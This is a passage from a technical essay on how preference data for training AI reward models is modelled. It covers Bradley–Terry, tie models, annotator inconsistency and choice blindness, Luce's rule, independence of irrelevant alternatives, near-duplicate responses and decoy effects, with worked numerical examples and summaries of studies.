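The developer gets the same record from each of them, with X chosen and Y rejected. If each answered many times and split evenly between X and Y, a Bradley–Terry model would give the two options equal scores in all four cases.

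Completeness holds for the indifferent annotator, and a tie button would let her answer honestly. It may also hold for the conflicted annotator, if an hour's reflection would settle the matter. It fails for the annotator who judges the replies incomparable, since she neither prefers one nor is indifferent between them, and for the annotator with no view, who has no preference yet.

### Values without a common unit

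Chang's *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability* defines two things as incommensurable if no unit of value can measure both, and as incomparable if no comparative relation holds between them, such as being better, worse or equally good. Chang's example is justice and mercy. Plausibly no unit measures both, but a state policy of proportional punishment still does more for a government's legitimacy than a parking officer's merciful decision not to write a ticket. So options can be comparable even when the values behind them are incommensurable. Incomparable things can't share a unit of value, however, because that unit would provide a way to compare them.

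X and Y can therefore be comparable even though accuracy and kindness have no common unit. But training a reward model requires the unit as well as the comparison, because it uses the size of the gap between two scores. The score therefore puts accuracy and kindness on one scale, even if annotators only reported which reply was better. Chang similarly argues that expected utility theory and cost–benefit analysis are at best crude heuristics if values are incommensurable.

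Chang also argues that two things can be compared only in a particular respect. Chalk and cheese, for example, can be compared in taste, and cheese tastes better. The question "Which response is better?" doesn't specify a respect. An annotator who can't answer it might easily say which reply would improve the story more and which would improve the writer's mood more. Some apparent incomparability may therefore come from a vague question.

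### The small-improvement argument

The usual argument that some options really are neither better, worse nor equal uses a small improvement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* illustrates it with Joseph Raz's example of a person choosing between successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. If they were exactly equal, a slightly better legal career, say with a little more pay, would beat the musical one. But it doesn't seem to. In general:

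1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. So A and B are not equally good either, since anything better than A would then be better than B.

A version for preferences is older. R. Duncan Luce published one in 1958 and credited it to Howard Raiffa.

The argument has a counterpart in comparison data. Let X+ be reply X with an awkward sentence fixed. An annotator picks X+ over X 95% of the time, but splits evenly between X and Y and between X+ and Y. Bradley–Terry can't fit all three results, because if X and Y had equal scores, X+ would have to beat Y 95% of the time too. If the developer asks about each pair equally often, the best fit puts Y's score halfway between those of X and X+, and predicts that X+ beats Y and Y beats X about 66% of the time each. The fitted model therefore includes two preferences that the annotator doesn't have,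 and understates her preference for X+ over X as 79% instead of 95%.

Some philosophers reply that one career may be better than the other by a margin she can't see, in which case the first premise is false and she would learn nothing from a small raise. Others reply that "better" may be vague, with borderline cases like those of "bald", so that it is neither true nor false that X is better than Y. *The small improvement argument* (2008) concludes that we can't use the argument to distinguish incomparability from this kind of indeterminacy.

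John Broome goes further and argues that vagueness leaves no room for incomparability. His argument depends on the principle that the slightest asymmetry in favor of one option makes it better, just as a scale tips toward the heavier object. Chang answers that this is plausible only for things measured in units, like weight, and whether value is such a thing is what's in dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports many counterexamples to the principle and advises caution about Broome's conclusion. But those counterexamples do not refute the simpler claim that vagueness is enough to explain the examples.

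Chang thinks many such pairs are comparable in a fourth way, called being on a par. Neither Mozart nor Michelangelo seems more creative, and their fields are too different for them to be exactly equal. Chang imagines a series of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo, in which each is slightly less creative than the last, and the final one is clearly less creative than Mozart. That final sculptor is therefore comparable with Mozart. If one small step can't turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, Michelangelo is comparable with Mozart too.

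These explanations call for different responses from a developer. If the annotator is ignorant, there is a right answer, and someone with more time or expertise could find it. If "better" is vague, the developer can sharpen the question, perhaps by writing in the guidelines that accuracy comes first, but that is itself a value judgment. If the replies are incomparable or on a par, neither choice is correct. Chang proposes that a machine facing a hard choice should stop and wait for human input. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) criticizes this proposal for not specifying which kind of AI it covers. A chatbot could easily follow it by asking the writer whether they want a frank assessment or encouragement. Giving X and Y equal scores doesn't make the chatbot ask, because it leaves the odds between the two replies unchanged.

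### One person with several priorities

Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, offer a formal model of the conflicted annotator. A person has several priorities, each of which ranks the options completely and transitively, and each priority has a weight. For a given pair, the weighted evidence for one option adds up to $s^+$ and the weighted evidence for the other to $s^-$. The model keeps the two totals separate:

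- If $s^+ + s^-$ is below a threshold, little is at stake and the person is indifferent.
- If $s^+ + s^-$ is above the threshold but the difference between the two totals is only a small fraction of it, the person is in conflict.
- Otherwise the person has a clear preference.

Their example of indifference is a runaway trolley that will hit either an old sandwich or a plastic bag, and their example of conflict is one that will hit either your mother or 1,000 strangers.

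Suppose an annotator gives accuracy, kindness and brevity equal weight. X leads Y by the full range of the scale on accuracy and trails by half the range on each of the other two, so X's weighted advantages ($s^+$) and disadvantages ($s^-$) each total 1/3. If the annotator instead compares X with a copy that opens with "Hi" rather than "Hello", both totals are 0. A Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between these totals, which is 0 in both cases, so it can't distinguish a hard choice from a trivial one.

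Flanigan and Si prove that Bradley–Terry is a special case of their model. Both thresholds must be zero, so nobody is ever in conflict or indifferent. Each priority must also apply to one case at a time, which rules out priorities that span many cases, such as treating groups proportionally. Each option then has a single score, the weighted sum of how well it does on each priority. Every Bradley–Terry model can be written this way.

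People do seem to have trouble deciding. Flanigan and Si reviewed 20 interviews from an earlier study in which people talked through three choices about who should receive a kidney. Eighteen showed some sign of indecision, and eight did so on at least two of the three choices. One person had to choose between a patient who had a dependent and would live ten more years and a patient who had no dependents and would live twenty, and said "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." Hedging and self-correction counted as signs of indecision, which is a low bar, and the stakes are higher than in a choice between chatbot replies.

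#### What forcing an answer costs

To measure the harm done by forcing an answer, Flanigan and Si simulated people choosing which of five candidates should receive something, where each candidate had five features. A learning algorithm presented pairs of candidates and estimated how much weight the person gave each feature, on the assumption that the answers followed the Bradley–Terry model. Simulated people had to answer even when they were undecided. The researchers varied how they did so and tested each way of answering with 40 sets of weights.

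| When undecided, the simulated person | Average loss from the learned rule | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| Flips a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Follows her most important priority | 1.1% | 17% |
| Picks the candidate most like herself | 2.6% | 39% |

The losses, measured as shares of the value at stake in the choice, are small on average, so a forced answer does little harm in ordinary decisions. The estimated weights were much further off, by 14% to 24% of the largest possible error, and a developer who used them to learn what people value would have been misled. In 38 of 40 runs, people who fell back on their top priority appeared to care about it more than they did. In 35 of 40, people who favored candidates like themselves appeared to value their own features.

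The worst-case column probably matters more for language models than for most uses of survey data. If the scores are badly wrong for some responses, reinforcement learning may find those responses as it searches for high scores. The simulation included no such search, and it described each candidate with five numbers, which are much simpler than prose.

#### What indecision reveals

Flanigan and Si then let the simulated people report that they were undecided. With moderately high thresholds, an algorithm that used these reports needed about 25 questions to estimate the weights closely. After 100 questions, its error was 0.014 out of a possible 2. An algorithm that forced answers had an error of 0.16, even though the simulated people resolved their indecision exactly as Bradley–Terry assumes. Discarding the undecided answers produced the largest error, 0.34.

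Reports of conflict help narrow down how much weight the annotator comparing X with Y gives to accuracy. Ignoring noise, a forced choice of X shows only that accuracy gets more than a third of her total weight. If she reports conflict instead, and the conflict threshold is a quarter, accuracy's share must be between about 0.23 and 0.45. This range is narrower because an undecided answer means that the considerations nearly balance, which is more specific than one side outweighing the other.

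Separating indifference from conflict made almost no difference to the speed of learning, so a single "I can't decide" button would be enough if speed were the only aim. But the developer still couldn't tell which pairs are trivial and which are morally hard. The simulated people reported their indecision accurately, apart from some random noise, whereas Flanigan and Si acknowledge that real people might press the button to save effort. They also acknowledge that the gains may shrink if the algorithm can't choose its questions. When the thresholds were so high that people were undecided about most pairs, the forced-answer algorithm did better.

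### Reward models with ties

A simpler remedy keeps one score per response and adds a tie as a third outcome. In the Rao–Kupper model of 1967, a response has to be ahead by some margin before it wins:

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y') - \log\theta\big)$$

The probability of a tie is 1 minus the combined probability of the two possible wins. If $\theta$ is 1, ties never happen and the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry. If $\theta$ is 2, two responses with equal scores tie a third of the time, and if $\theta$ is 5, they tie two thirds of the time.

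Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024) brought this model into reward learning in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*. They prove that Bradley–Terry training shrinks the gaps between scores if people's judgments follow the model but the screen forces a choice, and people who would rather report a tie choose at random. With $\theta$ at 5, a true gap of 1 becomes about 0.58 and a true gap of 3 becomes about 2.15. Small gaps shrink proportionally more, so the developer can't correct this by changing $\beta$, which rescales every gap by the same factor.

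A tie button doesn't help if the developer then discards the information it collects. Ties are frequent in comparisons of chatbots, and *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) describes an earlier ranking method that counts each tie as half a win and half a loss. On average, this gives a Bradley–Terry model the same data as making people flip a coin whenever they would have chosen a tie.

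*Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) gives a compact form of the Davidson model of 1970. Each response wins with probability proportional to $e^{r}$, and a tie has probability proportional to $\nu e^{(r+r')/2}$, where $\nu$ sets how common ties are. Bradley–Terry holds exactly among the answers that aren't ties, which is not true of the Rao–Kupper model. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) builds both models into DPO.

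It is still unclear how much reward models gain in practice from training on ties. Liu and colleagues found that language models fine-tuned with ties clearly outperformed those fine-tuned without, but other language models had supplied the tie labels. They name the lack of human data with ties as their main limitation. To show that ties are common, they cite pairs of replies in Anthropic's data that received nearly the same average score from ten reward models. In one pair, a user wants a running routine and both replies ask what kind, which looks like a case of indifference. In another, one reply lists several themes of *Oliver Twist* while the other discusses poverty and the needs of children. Their similar scores could just as well mean that the replies are good and bad in different ways.

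Both tie models treat every tie as a sign that two scores are close. They can still explain why an annotator can't choose between Y and either X or X+, yet prefers X+ to X. If a tie means a gap smaller than some threshold, Y can score between X and X+, within the threshold of each, while X+ scores far enough above X to win. But suppose the reply is improved again, to X++, and the annotator clearly prefers each version to the one before but still can't choose between any of them and Y. X++ must then score more than twice the threshold above X, so no score for Y can be within the threshold of both. A developer could run this test with a few edits to learn whether annotators find two replies too close to call or too different to compare.

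### Whether there is a preference to record

A tie button, or an "I can't decide" button, assumes that the annotator knows her own state of mind, but survey research gives reasons to doubt this. In 1964, Philip Converse found that when people answered the same political questions months apart, their answers were only weakly correlated on several issues. Many apparently had no opinion and answered anyway, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that even when people have relevant concerns, they often construct a preference on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. For example, people choose differently depending on whether a treatment is described as having a 90% survival rate or a 10% mortality rate.

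*Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reviews this work and looks for the same problem in two datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbot replies, and in PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful requests were. Both datasets used scales of about 100 points, and nobody had to choose one item over another, so forced choice can't be the whole problem. An annotator with no view could have chosen the middle of the scale.

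In PRISM they found 44 cases in which someone scored an identical exchange twice and the scores differed by at least 15 points, with an average difference of 35. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the prompt "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Of these 44 inconsistent cases, they classified 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences, such as scores of 87 and 54 for a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The classification depends partly on content, because they count a case as a non-attitude when the exchange gives no plausible basis for a preference. The person who scored the greeting may have been sure about the greeting but unsure what a perfect score for it would mean.

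PluriHarms includes pairs of requests that have the same meaning but different wording. Ratings for the two requests were within 15 points of each other in 71% of cases and more than 30 points apart in 17%. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to the same request in different technical language.

More worryingly, annotators with above-average inconsistency rated requests 13 points less harmful than the others did. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the highly inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful flipped for 18.6% of requests. Some of those verdicts would presumably have flipped if they had removed the same number of people at random, because removing a few people can change a close vote. Also, someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, which could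 explain part of the link between consistency and higher harm ratings. Even so, these results are evidence against treating inconsistency as random noise around a shared opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unclear whether filtering out these annotators would improve a reward model.

Inattention can explain some of this, but the inconsistencies persisted among people who passed attention checks. Demographic and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation, so a developer couldn't use them to screen out inconsistent respondents in advance.

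### What a swapped choice shows

In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of AI responses and sometimes had to explain their choice on the next page. In four of each person's trials, that page showed the response they had rejected, labelled as the one they had chosen. Participants pointed out the swap in 18 of 200 trials, or 9%, and 39 of the 50 never did. Psychologists call this choice blindness. In the original experiments, which used photographs of faces, people noticed about 13% of swaps.

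One participant chose an answer explaining that Lucifer is called the morning star because of the planet Venus. When later shown the rejected answer, which claimed that Lucifer is a planet, the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

Wu takes the results as evidence that annotators construct their preferences in response to how the question is asked. But failing to notice a swap doesn't show that the original choice was arbitrary. A participant might have preferred one answer for good reasons and forgotten a second later which of two unfamiliar texts it was. The page showed only one response, so participants couldn't check. Some may have noticed the swap but trusted the website or not bothered to object. The interface had also recorded the first click correctly, and an ordinary annotation site doesn't swap responses afterward.

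The explanations support this more modest reading. In 34.5% of the swapped trials, participants described features of the response they had originally chosen, even though the other one was in front of them, so they kept some of their original judgment at least a third of the time. In 35.5%, they wrote something too general to classify, such as "Good response. I like it". In 21%, they described features of the swapped response. People can therefore sincerely give reasons for a choice they never made, so an explanation doesn't prove that the preference already existed.

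Wu also cites studies in which the swap changed what people did afterward, which is stronger evidence that people construct their preferences. People who accepted a swapped face tended to favor it in later choices, and people whose political answers researchers had secretly reversed shifted their voting intentions. If misleading people about their earlier answers changed their preferences, those preferences can't have been very settled.

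### Asking again

Asking the same question again is a direct test of whether a preference is stable. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small test like this. Participants compared answers to questions they had put to ChatGPT themselves, so they had more reason than most annotators to have a view. The scale included "about the same", which they used in 148 of 821 judgments. Ten participants returned three days later and repeated a total of 75 comparisons in which they had originally preferred one answer. They preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time. The rate was 73.9% when they had originally called it much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better, but with so few comparisons, that difference could be due to chance.

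The 68% agreement is not far above the 50% or so that random clicking would produce (somewhat less here, because a repeat of "about the same" counted as a change). Leaving ties aside, we would expect 68% if every participant had a clear preference on every pair and picked the preferred option 80% of the time. They would pick the preferred option both times with probability 0.64 and the other option both times with probability 0.04. We would also expect 68% if participants had firm preferences on 36% of pairs and flipped a coin on the rest. Nearly every answer carries information in the first case, while most carry none in the second. Two answers per pair aren't enough to distinguish these cases. Tversky collected 20 per pair in his gambling experiments, which would be enough, but few developers would pay for that.

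### Whether the noise averages out

Developers can reasonably argue that random errors should cancel out because reward models learn from tens or hundreds of thousands of comparisons, and that people reliably judge clear differences in quality. Ghafouri and colleagues accept the second claim for many RLHF tasks.

For purely random errors, the first claim is right about the order of responses. If a fraction $f$ of answers comes out reversed at random, a true choice rate $p$ becomes

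$$\tfrac12 + (1-2f)\big(p - \tfrac12\big)$$

which stays on the same side of 50% as long as $f$ is less than half. The size of the gap doesn't survive. With a tenth of the answers reversed, a response that should win 90% of the time wins 82%, and its Bradley–Terry lead falls from about 2.2 to 1.5. More data would only measure the smaller gap more precisely. If annotators guess more often on some topics than on others, the gaps on those topics shrink more, and training pushes the model less hard there.

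Wu tested this on reward models by randomly reversing labels in Anthropic's published preference data. The average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected responses halved when 16% of labels were reversed for a small model and 33% for a larger one. Accuracy, the measure developers usually watch, hardly changed. For the small model, it fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels reversed and by 4.5 points with 30%. A person who guesses reverses the label only half the time, so reversing 16% of labels corresponds to guessing on about a third of comparisons. It therefore takes a lot of guessing to halve the gap, which somewhat supports the defense, although the data already contained errors before Wu added any. Commercial reward models are also larger and may tolerate more.

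But errors can also lean in one direction, and averaging doesn't remove that bias. The simulated people who favored candidates like themselves did more damage than those who chose at random, and more data would not have corrected it. The inconsistent annotators in PluriHarms tended to call things harmless.

The claim about clear differences holds up fairly well. When one request in a PluriHarms pair was plainly more harmful than the other, annotators got the order wrong by more than 15 points only 7.9% of the time. The retest is less encouraging, since 12 of the 46 "much better" judgments didn't repeat after three days, but that is a small sample.

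However, clear cases may not be enough to train a good reward model. In Wu's test, reversing the labels on the 30% of pairs with the narrowest score gaps nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing the 30% with the widest gaps left it largely intact. The test overstates the damage undecided annotators would do, because guessing is milder than systematic reversal, but it suggests that reward models learn a good deal from close pairs.

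A developer can discard the weak judgments. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* did this after its retest, keeping only the "much better" answers, which reduced 821 judgments to 291. That probably makes the remaining labels more reliable, but it also removes many of the comparisons in which a person's values conflict. In Flanigan and Si's simulations, the algorithm that discarded undecided answers learned those values worst.

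## Best-of-k choice: the effect of the other options on the list

A best-of-k choice can collect preferences faster than pairwise comparison because one click puts the winner above every other reply on the screen, but it doesn't record how the losers compare with each other. Developers usually fill that gap by assuming that the odds of choosing one reply over another don't depend on what else is on the list.

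### Luce's rule and the Plackett–Luce model

The Luce choice rule, in which people pick options in proportion to their weights, comes from a 1959 book by the psychologist R. Duncan Luce and applies to lists of any length. If the weight of response $y$ is $e^{r(x,y)}$, the probability that an annotator picks it from a list $S$ is

$$P(y \mid x, S) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)}}{\sum_{y' \in S} e^{r(x,y')}}$$

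With two responses on the list, this is the Bradley–Terry formula. If responses X, Y and Z have weights 3, 2 and 1, the annotator picks X half the time from all three and 60% of the time when only X and Y are listed.

IIA follows in one step. The sum in the denominator is the same for every response on the list, so it cancels when we divide one probability by another:

$$\frac{P(y \mid x, S)}{P(y' \mid x, S)} = e^{\,r(x,y) - r(x,y')}$$

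The list $S$ has dropped out. The annotator picks X 1.5 times as often as Y whether or not Z is there.

Conversely, IIA implies Luce's rule if every option has some chance of being picked, so assuming IIA amounts to assuming Luce's rule. Each option's weight can be set to the probability that the person picks it from the full set. Under IIA, the ratio between any two options' probabilities stays the same on every shorter list, and because the probabilities on a list add up to 1, these ratios determine them.

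IIA is convenient because it lets researchers infer pairwise choices from choices among longer lists. Seshadri, Peysakhovich and Ugander (2019), in *Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data*, give the example of a person who picks *a* 80% of the time, *b* 10% and *c* 10% from a list of three. Under IIA, she must pick *a* over *b* about 89% of the time and split evenly between *b* and *c*. Without IIA, her choices from the list are compatible with any pairwise results.

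The Plackett–Luce model extends the rule to full rankings. It treats a ranking as a series of best-of choices, in which the person picks the best option, then the best of those left, and so on:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \succ \dots \succ y_k \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{k-1} \frac{e^{r(x,y_i)}}{\sum_{j=i}^{k} e^{r(x,y_j)}}$$

If X, Y and Z have weights of 3, 2 and 1, the ranking X, Y, Z has probability 3/6 × 2/3, or one third. X ranks above Y with probability 60%, the same as in a direct comparison.

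### Near-duplicates

Gérard Debreu raised the classic objection in a 1960 review of Luce's book. Suppose a person choosing between a recording of Debussy's string quartet and a recording of Beethoven's Eighth Symphony picks Debussy 60% of the time. Now add a second recording of the same symphony, by a different conductor, that she likes exactly as much as the first. Under Luce's rule, she would pick Debussy only 3/7 of the time, or 43%, so adding the recording would change her usual choice from Debussy to Beethoven. More plausibly, she would still pick Debussy about 60% of the time and split the other 40% between the two Beethoven recordings.

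This problem arises because Luce's rule, like Bradley–Terry, assumes that the random errors for different options are independent. When the scores describe a population, an option's error is the difference between how much one person likes it and how much the average person does. Independence then means that someone who likes the first Beethoven recording more than the average person does is no more likely than anyone else to feel that way about the second.

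Lists of AI responses are full of near-duplicates because a language model's responses to a prompt tend to cluster around a few answers, each of which can be worded in many ways (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*). The number of versions of an answer that the annotator sees depends on people's preferences and on how the developer sampled and filtered the responses.

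Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF and IIA*, work out what this does to a reward model. Their example fits the replies to the user with the short story. Suppose 60% of annotators want a kind reply and 40% want an accurate one, and nobody cares which of two kind replies, or which of two accurate ones, the user gets. Shown the kind reply Y and the accurate reply X, 60% pick Y, so Y's score is higher by $\ln(3/2)$, or about 0.41. Now add Y′, a reworded copy of Y. The 60% split evenly between the copies, so Y gets 30% of the choices, Y′ gets 30% and X gets 40%. Fitting Luce's rule to these shares gives

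$$r(X) - r(Y) = \ln\frac{0.40}{0.30} = \ln\frac{4}{3} \approx 0.29$$

The reward model now ranks the accurate reply first, although no one's preferences have changed and most people still want the kind one. Its three scores reproduce the shares exactly, so a developer who checked only the model's fit to these lists would find nothing wrong.

Reinforcement learning can magnify even a gap as small as 0.29. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to write each of the three replies, and the developer sets $\beta$, the weight of the penalty for moving away from that model, to 0.1. The trained model then writes X about 90% of the time if it was trained on the scores from the list, but less than 1% of the time if it was trained on the scores from pairs.

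#### When the majority's kind loses

Real lists vary in how many replies of each kind they hold. Xu and colleagues prove that with enough data, and under the same all-or-nothing preferences, the fit goes wrong if the share of people who favor the majority's kind is smaller than that kind's average share of the list. The average counts only lists that contain both kinds, because the others say nothing about which kind people prefer. If the language model writes the majority's kind with probability $\zeta$ and each list has $k$ responses, that average share is

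$$F(\zeta) = \frac{\zeta - \zeta^k}{1 - \zeta^k - (1-\zeta)^k}$$

For pairs, $F$ is always one half, because a mixed pair has one response of each type, so the type that most annotators prefer always ranks higher. For lists of four from a model that writes kind replies 80% of the time, $F$ is about 66%, so support from 60% of annotators is not enough for the fit to rank kind replies first. If the model wrote kind replies only 60% of the time, $F$ would be about 56%, and the same support would be enough.

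The kind of reply the majority prefers is at a disadvantage when the model already writes it more often than people favor it, because similar replies split the votes. A round of training that makes the popular kind more common can therefore cause the next round to favor the other kind. Xu and colleagues simulated a population split 60 to 40, starting from a model that wrote the majority's preferred kind 80% of the time. The model consistently wrote that kind after training on pairs, but consistently wrote the other after training on longer lists.

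The example assumes that annotators are indifferent between replies of the same type. If they strongly preferred one kind reply to another, IIA might be closer to the truth. But developers who sample several replies from one model should probably expect some to be near-copies.

### Turning one answer into pairs

Xu and colleagues suggest that a developer could convert each answer into several pairwise choices, which might be more robust. Whether it is depends on which pairs the developer records. The obvious method is to record that the winner beat each loser. Out of 100 annotators, the 40 who chose X add 40 wins for X over Y, and the 30 who chose Y add 30 wins for Y over X. The 30 who chose Y′ add nothing to this pair, although all of them would have picked Y over X. With 40 wins to 30, the Bradley–Terry gap is again $\ln(4/3)$.

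A full ranking records the preferences that the single click left out. The 60 annotators who want kindness rank both Y and Y′ above X, and the other 40 put X on top. If the developer splits the rankings into pairs, Y beats X by 60 to 40, as in a direct comparison. Fitting the Plackett–Luce model to whole rankings also puts Y first but overstates its lead, at $\ln 2$. Once an annotator has picked Y, the model counts her choice of Y′ over X as new evidence against X, although it only repeats the preference she has already shown.

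| What 100 annotators provide | How the developer fits it | Score of X minus score of Y |
|---|---|---|
| A choice between X and Y | Bradley–Terry | −0.41 |
| The best of X, Y and Y′ | Luce's rule | +0.29 |
| The best of X, Y and Y′ | Winner beats each loser, then Bradley–Terry | +0.29 |
| A ranking of X, Y and Y′ | All three pairs, then Bradley–Terry | −0.41 |
| A ranking of X, Y and Y′ | Plackett–Luce | −0.69 |

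This is a point in favor of splitting rankings into all their pairs, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT.

### The Oppenheimer experiment

Xu and colleagues tested whether the error appears with a real reward model. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" GPT-3.5 tended to give a short "no", while GPT-4 tended to add who Oppenheimer was. From these responses they built two training sets of 800 preference questions each. Every question in the first set offered one response from each model, and every question in the second offered one from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4.

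GPT-4 simulated all of the human choosers, with instructions to look for a concise answer 30% of the time and an informative one 70% of the time. It picked a GPT-4 response in about 70% of cases whether the list had two responses or four. The researchers then trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 as the reward model and tested it on 1,000 new pairs.

After training on pairs, the reward model scored the chosen response higher about 70% of the time, which is about the best that any fixed preference for one kind of response could do. After training on lists of four, its accuracy fell below 50%, and it tended to score the GPT-3.5 responses higher. Luce's rule predicts this reversal, because three GPT-4 responses sharing 70% of the choices get about 23% each, while the lone GPT-3.5 response gets 30%.

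The experiment shows that a neural network trained on actual text can make the same mistake as a model with three fitted numbers, but not how often this happens in practice. Xu and colleagues report only one prompt, though they say that others gave similar results, and its one-word answer leaves little room for responses of the same kind to differ. They also fixed every list at three to one. Human choosers might have had favorites among the GPT-4 responses, and a developer who drew lists at random from a mix of models would get less lopsided ones.

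### Clones in pairwise data

Asking people to compare only two responses at a time doesn't entirely remove the problem. Voting theorists call near-identical candidates clones, and want a voting rule to give the same result when someone adds one. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) propose a similar requirement for reward models. When someone adds a response very close to an existing one, the two should get nearly equal scores, and every other score should stay nearly the same. They prove that standard Bradley–Terry training doesn't meet this requirement, even when the developer knows exactly how often people prefer each response to every other.

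Their proof uses three groups of people with circular majorities, which we can illustrate with three descriptions of Paris. The first group, 40% of the population, ranks them romance, art, food. The second, 30%, ranks them food, romance, art. The third, also 30%, ranks them art, food, romance. Each group's ranking is transitive, but majorities prefer romance to art, art to food, and food to romance. The table shows how often each description wins and its total wins against the others, first with one food description and then with two.

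| Description | Against romance | Against art | Against food | Total | Total with a second food description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romance | – | 0.64 | 0.45 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| Art | 0.36 | – | 0.64 | 1.00 | 1.64 |
| Food | 0.55 | 0.36 | – | 0.91 | 1.41 |

When every pair is equally common in the data, Bradley–Terry scores rank responses by their average win rate, which voting theorists call the Borda count. Romance ranks first until the second food description is added. Art usually beats food and romance usually loses to it, so the addition moves art into first place. Copying the food description has the same effect as asking about food more often. If the pooled answers fit Bradley–Terry exactly, copies would not change the ranking, because the same scores would still fit every pair.

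#### The reweighted loss

Procaccia and colleagues fix this by giving less weight to responses in crowded regions. They represent each response as a point in space, using an embedding (a list of numbers that a language model computes from a text, so that similar texts get similar numbers). The weight $w(y)$ is the fraction of the space that lies closer to $y$ than to any other response in the data. The developer then minimizes

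$$-\sum_{y,\,y'} w(y)\,w(y')\,p(y \succ y')\,\log\sigma\big(r(y)-r(y')\big) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{y} w(y)\,r(y)^2$$

where $p(y \succ y')$ is how often people prefer $y$ to $y'$, and the last term keeps the scores from growing without limit.

In one example, three responses sit at three corners of a square. The two at opposite corners get weights of 0.375 each, and the one between them gets 0.25. When a near-copy is added beside one of the opposite corners, the original's weight falls to 0.025 and the copy gets 0.395. Together they count for 0.42, not much more than the original did alone. The other two weights fall slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24. Because a cluster of copies keeps roughly the weight of a single response, the fitted scores barely change. Procaccia and colleagues prove that this holds in general, provided each annotator values nearby responses about equally.

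In an illustration of this, GPT-4o-mini wrote descriptions of Paris and played three types of annotator with the preferences above. One set of 1,000 comparisons covered romance, art and food. The other also included descriptions focused on restaurants, which were near-copies of the food descriptions. With the standard loss, adding the restaurant descriptions changed the topic with the highest average score from romance to art, while the averages stayed about the same with the weighted loss.

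Like the Oppenheimer experiment, this one used a single prompt and no human annotators, and the researchers chose groups that would produce a cycle. They note that the experiment doesn't show how common clones are, and that ordinary answers to "Describe Paris" might mix the topics.

Computing the weights also requires deciding which responses count as close. Halpern and colleagues note that the guarantee holds only relative to the chosen embedding and distance measure. An embedding that mostly reflects subject matter may place a blunt and a gentle version of the same verdict on a short story close together, though an annotator who cares about kindness would not call them copies. Two answers that differ in a single digit may be even closer, and one may be wrong. The reweighting therefore replaces an assumption about how people choose with an assumption about which differences between texts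 matter to them.

#### Scores based on the number of wordings

Some training methods use no separate reward model and score a response by the model's own probability of writing it. Xu and colleagues show that these methods can go wrong on ordinary pairs. Suppose people prefer the first of two ideas to the second by 60 to 40, and there are 10 ways to word the first idea but 100 ways to word the second. The method makes each wording of the first idea 1.5 times as probable as each wording of the second. The total odds are then 15 to 100, so the first idea appears only 13% of the time. Since a long answer has more possible wordings than a short one, Xu and colleagues expect such methods to favor long answers. DPO avoids this problem on pairs because it compares the model's probabilities with those of the starting model, but Xu and colleagues prove that it fails on longer lists just as a separate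 reward model does.

### When the list changes what people want

In the examples so far, each person's tastes stay the same whatever is on the list. IIA fails because people differ, and because a person tends to feel the same way about similar options. Psychologists and marketing researchers have also reported cases in which adding an option seems to change how a person judges the others.

Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto described the attraction effect in 1982. *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) adapts their design to phones. One phone costs $130 and has a quality rating of 40, and another costs $350 and has a rating of 60. The experimenter then adds a decoy that is worse than one phone on both price and quality, but better than the other on one of them. For example, a $400 phone with a rating of 55 costs more and has a lower rating than the $350 phone,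 but has a higher rating than the $130 phone. Huber, Payne and Puto found that adding a decoy tended to increase the share of people who chose the option that beat it in every respect, even though hardly anyone should want the decoy itself.

No mixture of people with fixed preferences can produce that result. A person's favorite option on a list remains her favorite when other options are removed. Adding options therefore cannot raise the share of people who choose an existing one. Debreu's example is consistent with this limit, but the attraction effect is not.

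In the compromise effect, an option gains share when a new option makes it the middle one. Itamar Simonson and Amos Tversky reported an example in 1992. People choosing between a $170 camera and a $240 camera split evenly. When another group could also choose a $470 camera, 57% took the $240 one, 22% the cheapest and 21% the most expensive. The cheapest camera's share fell by more than half, although we would expect the $470 camera to draw most of its buyers from people who would otherwise have bought the $240 one. The odds between the two original cameras moved to about 2.6 to 1 in favor of the $240 one, whereas under independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) they should have stayed even.

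#### The failed replications

Researchers dispute how far these findings extend beyond the laboratory. In 2014, Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin reported that the attraction effect appeared when every attribute was a number, as in the phone example, but typically not when people could taste a drink or see a photograph of a hotel room. The same year, Sybil Yang and Michael Lynn reported few reliable effects across dozens of attempts.

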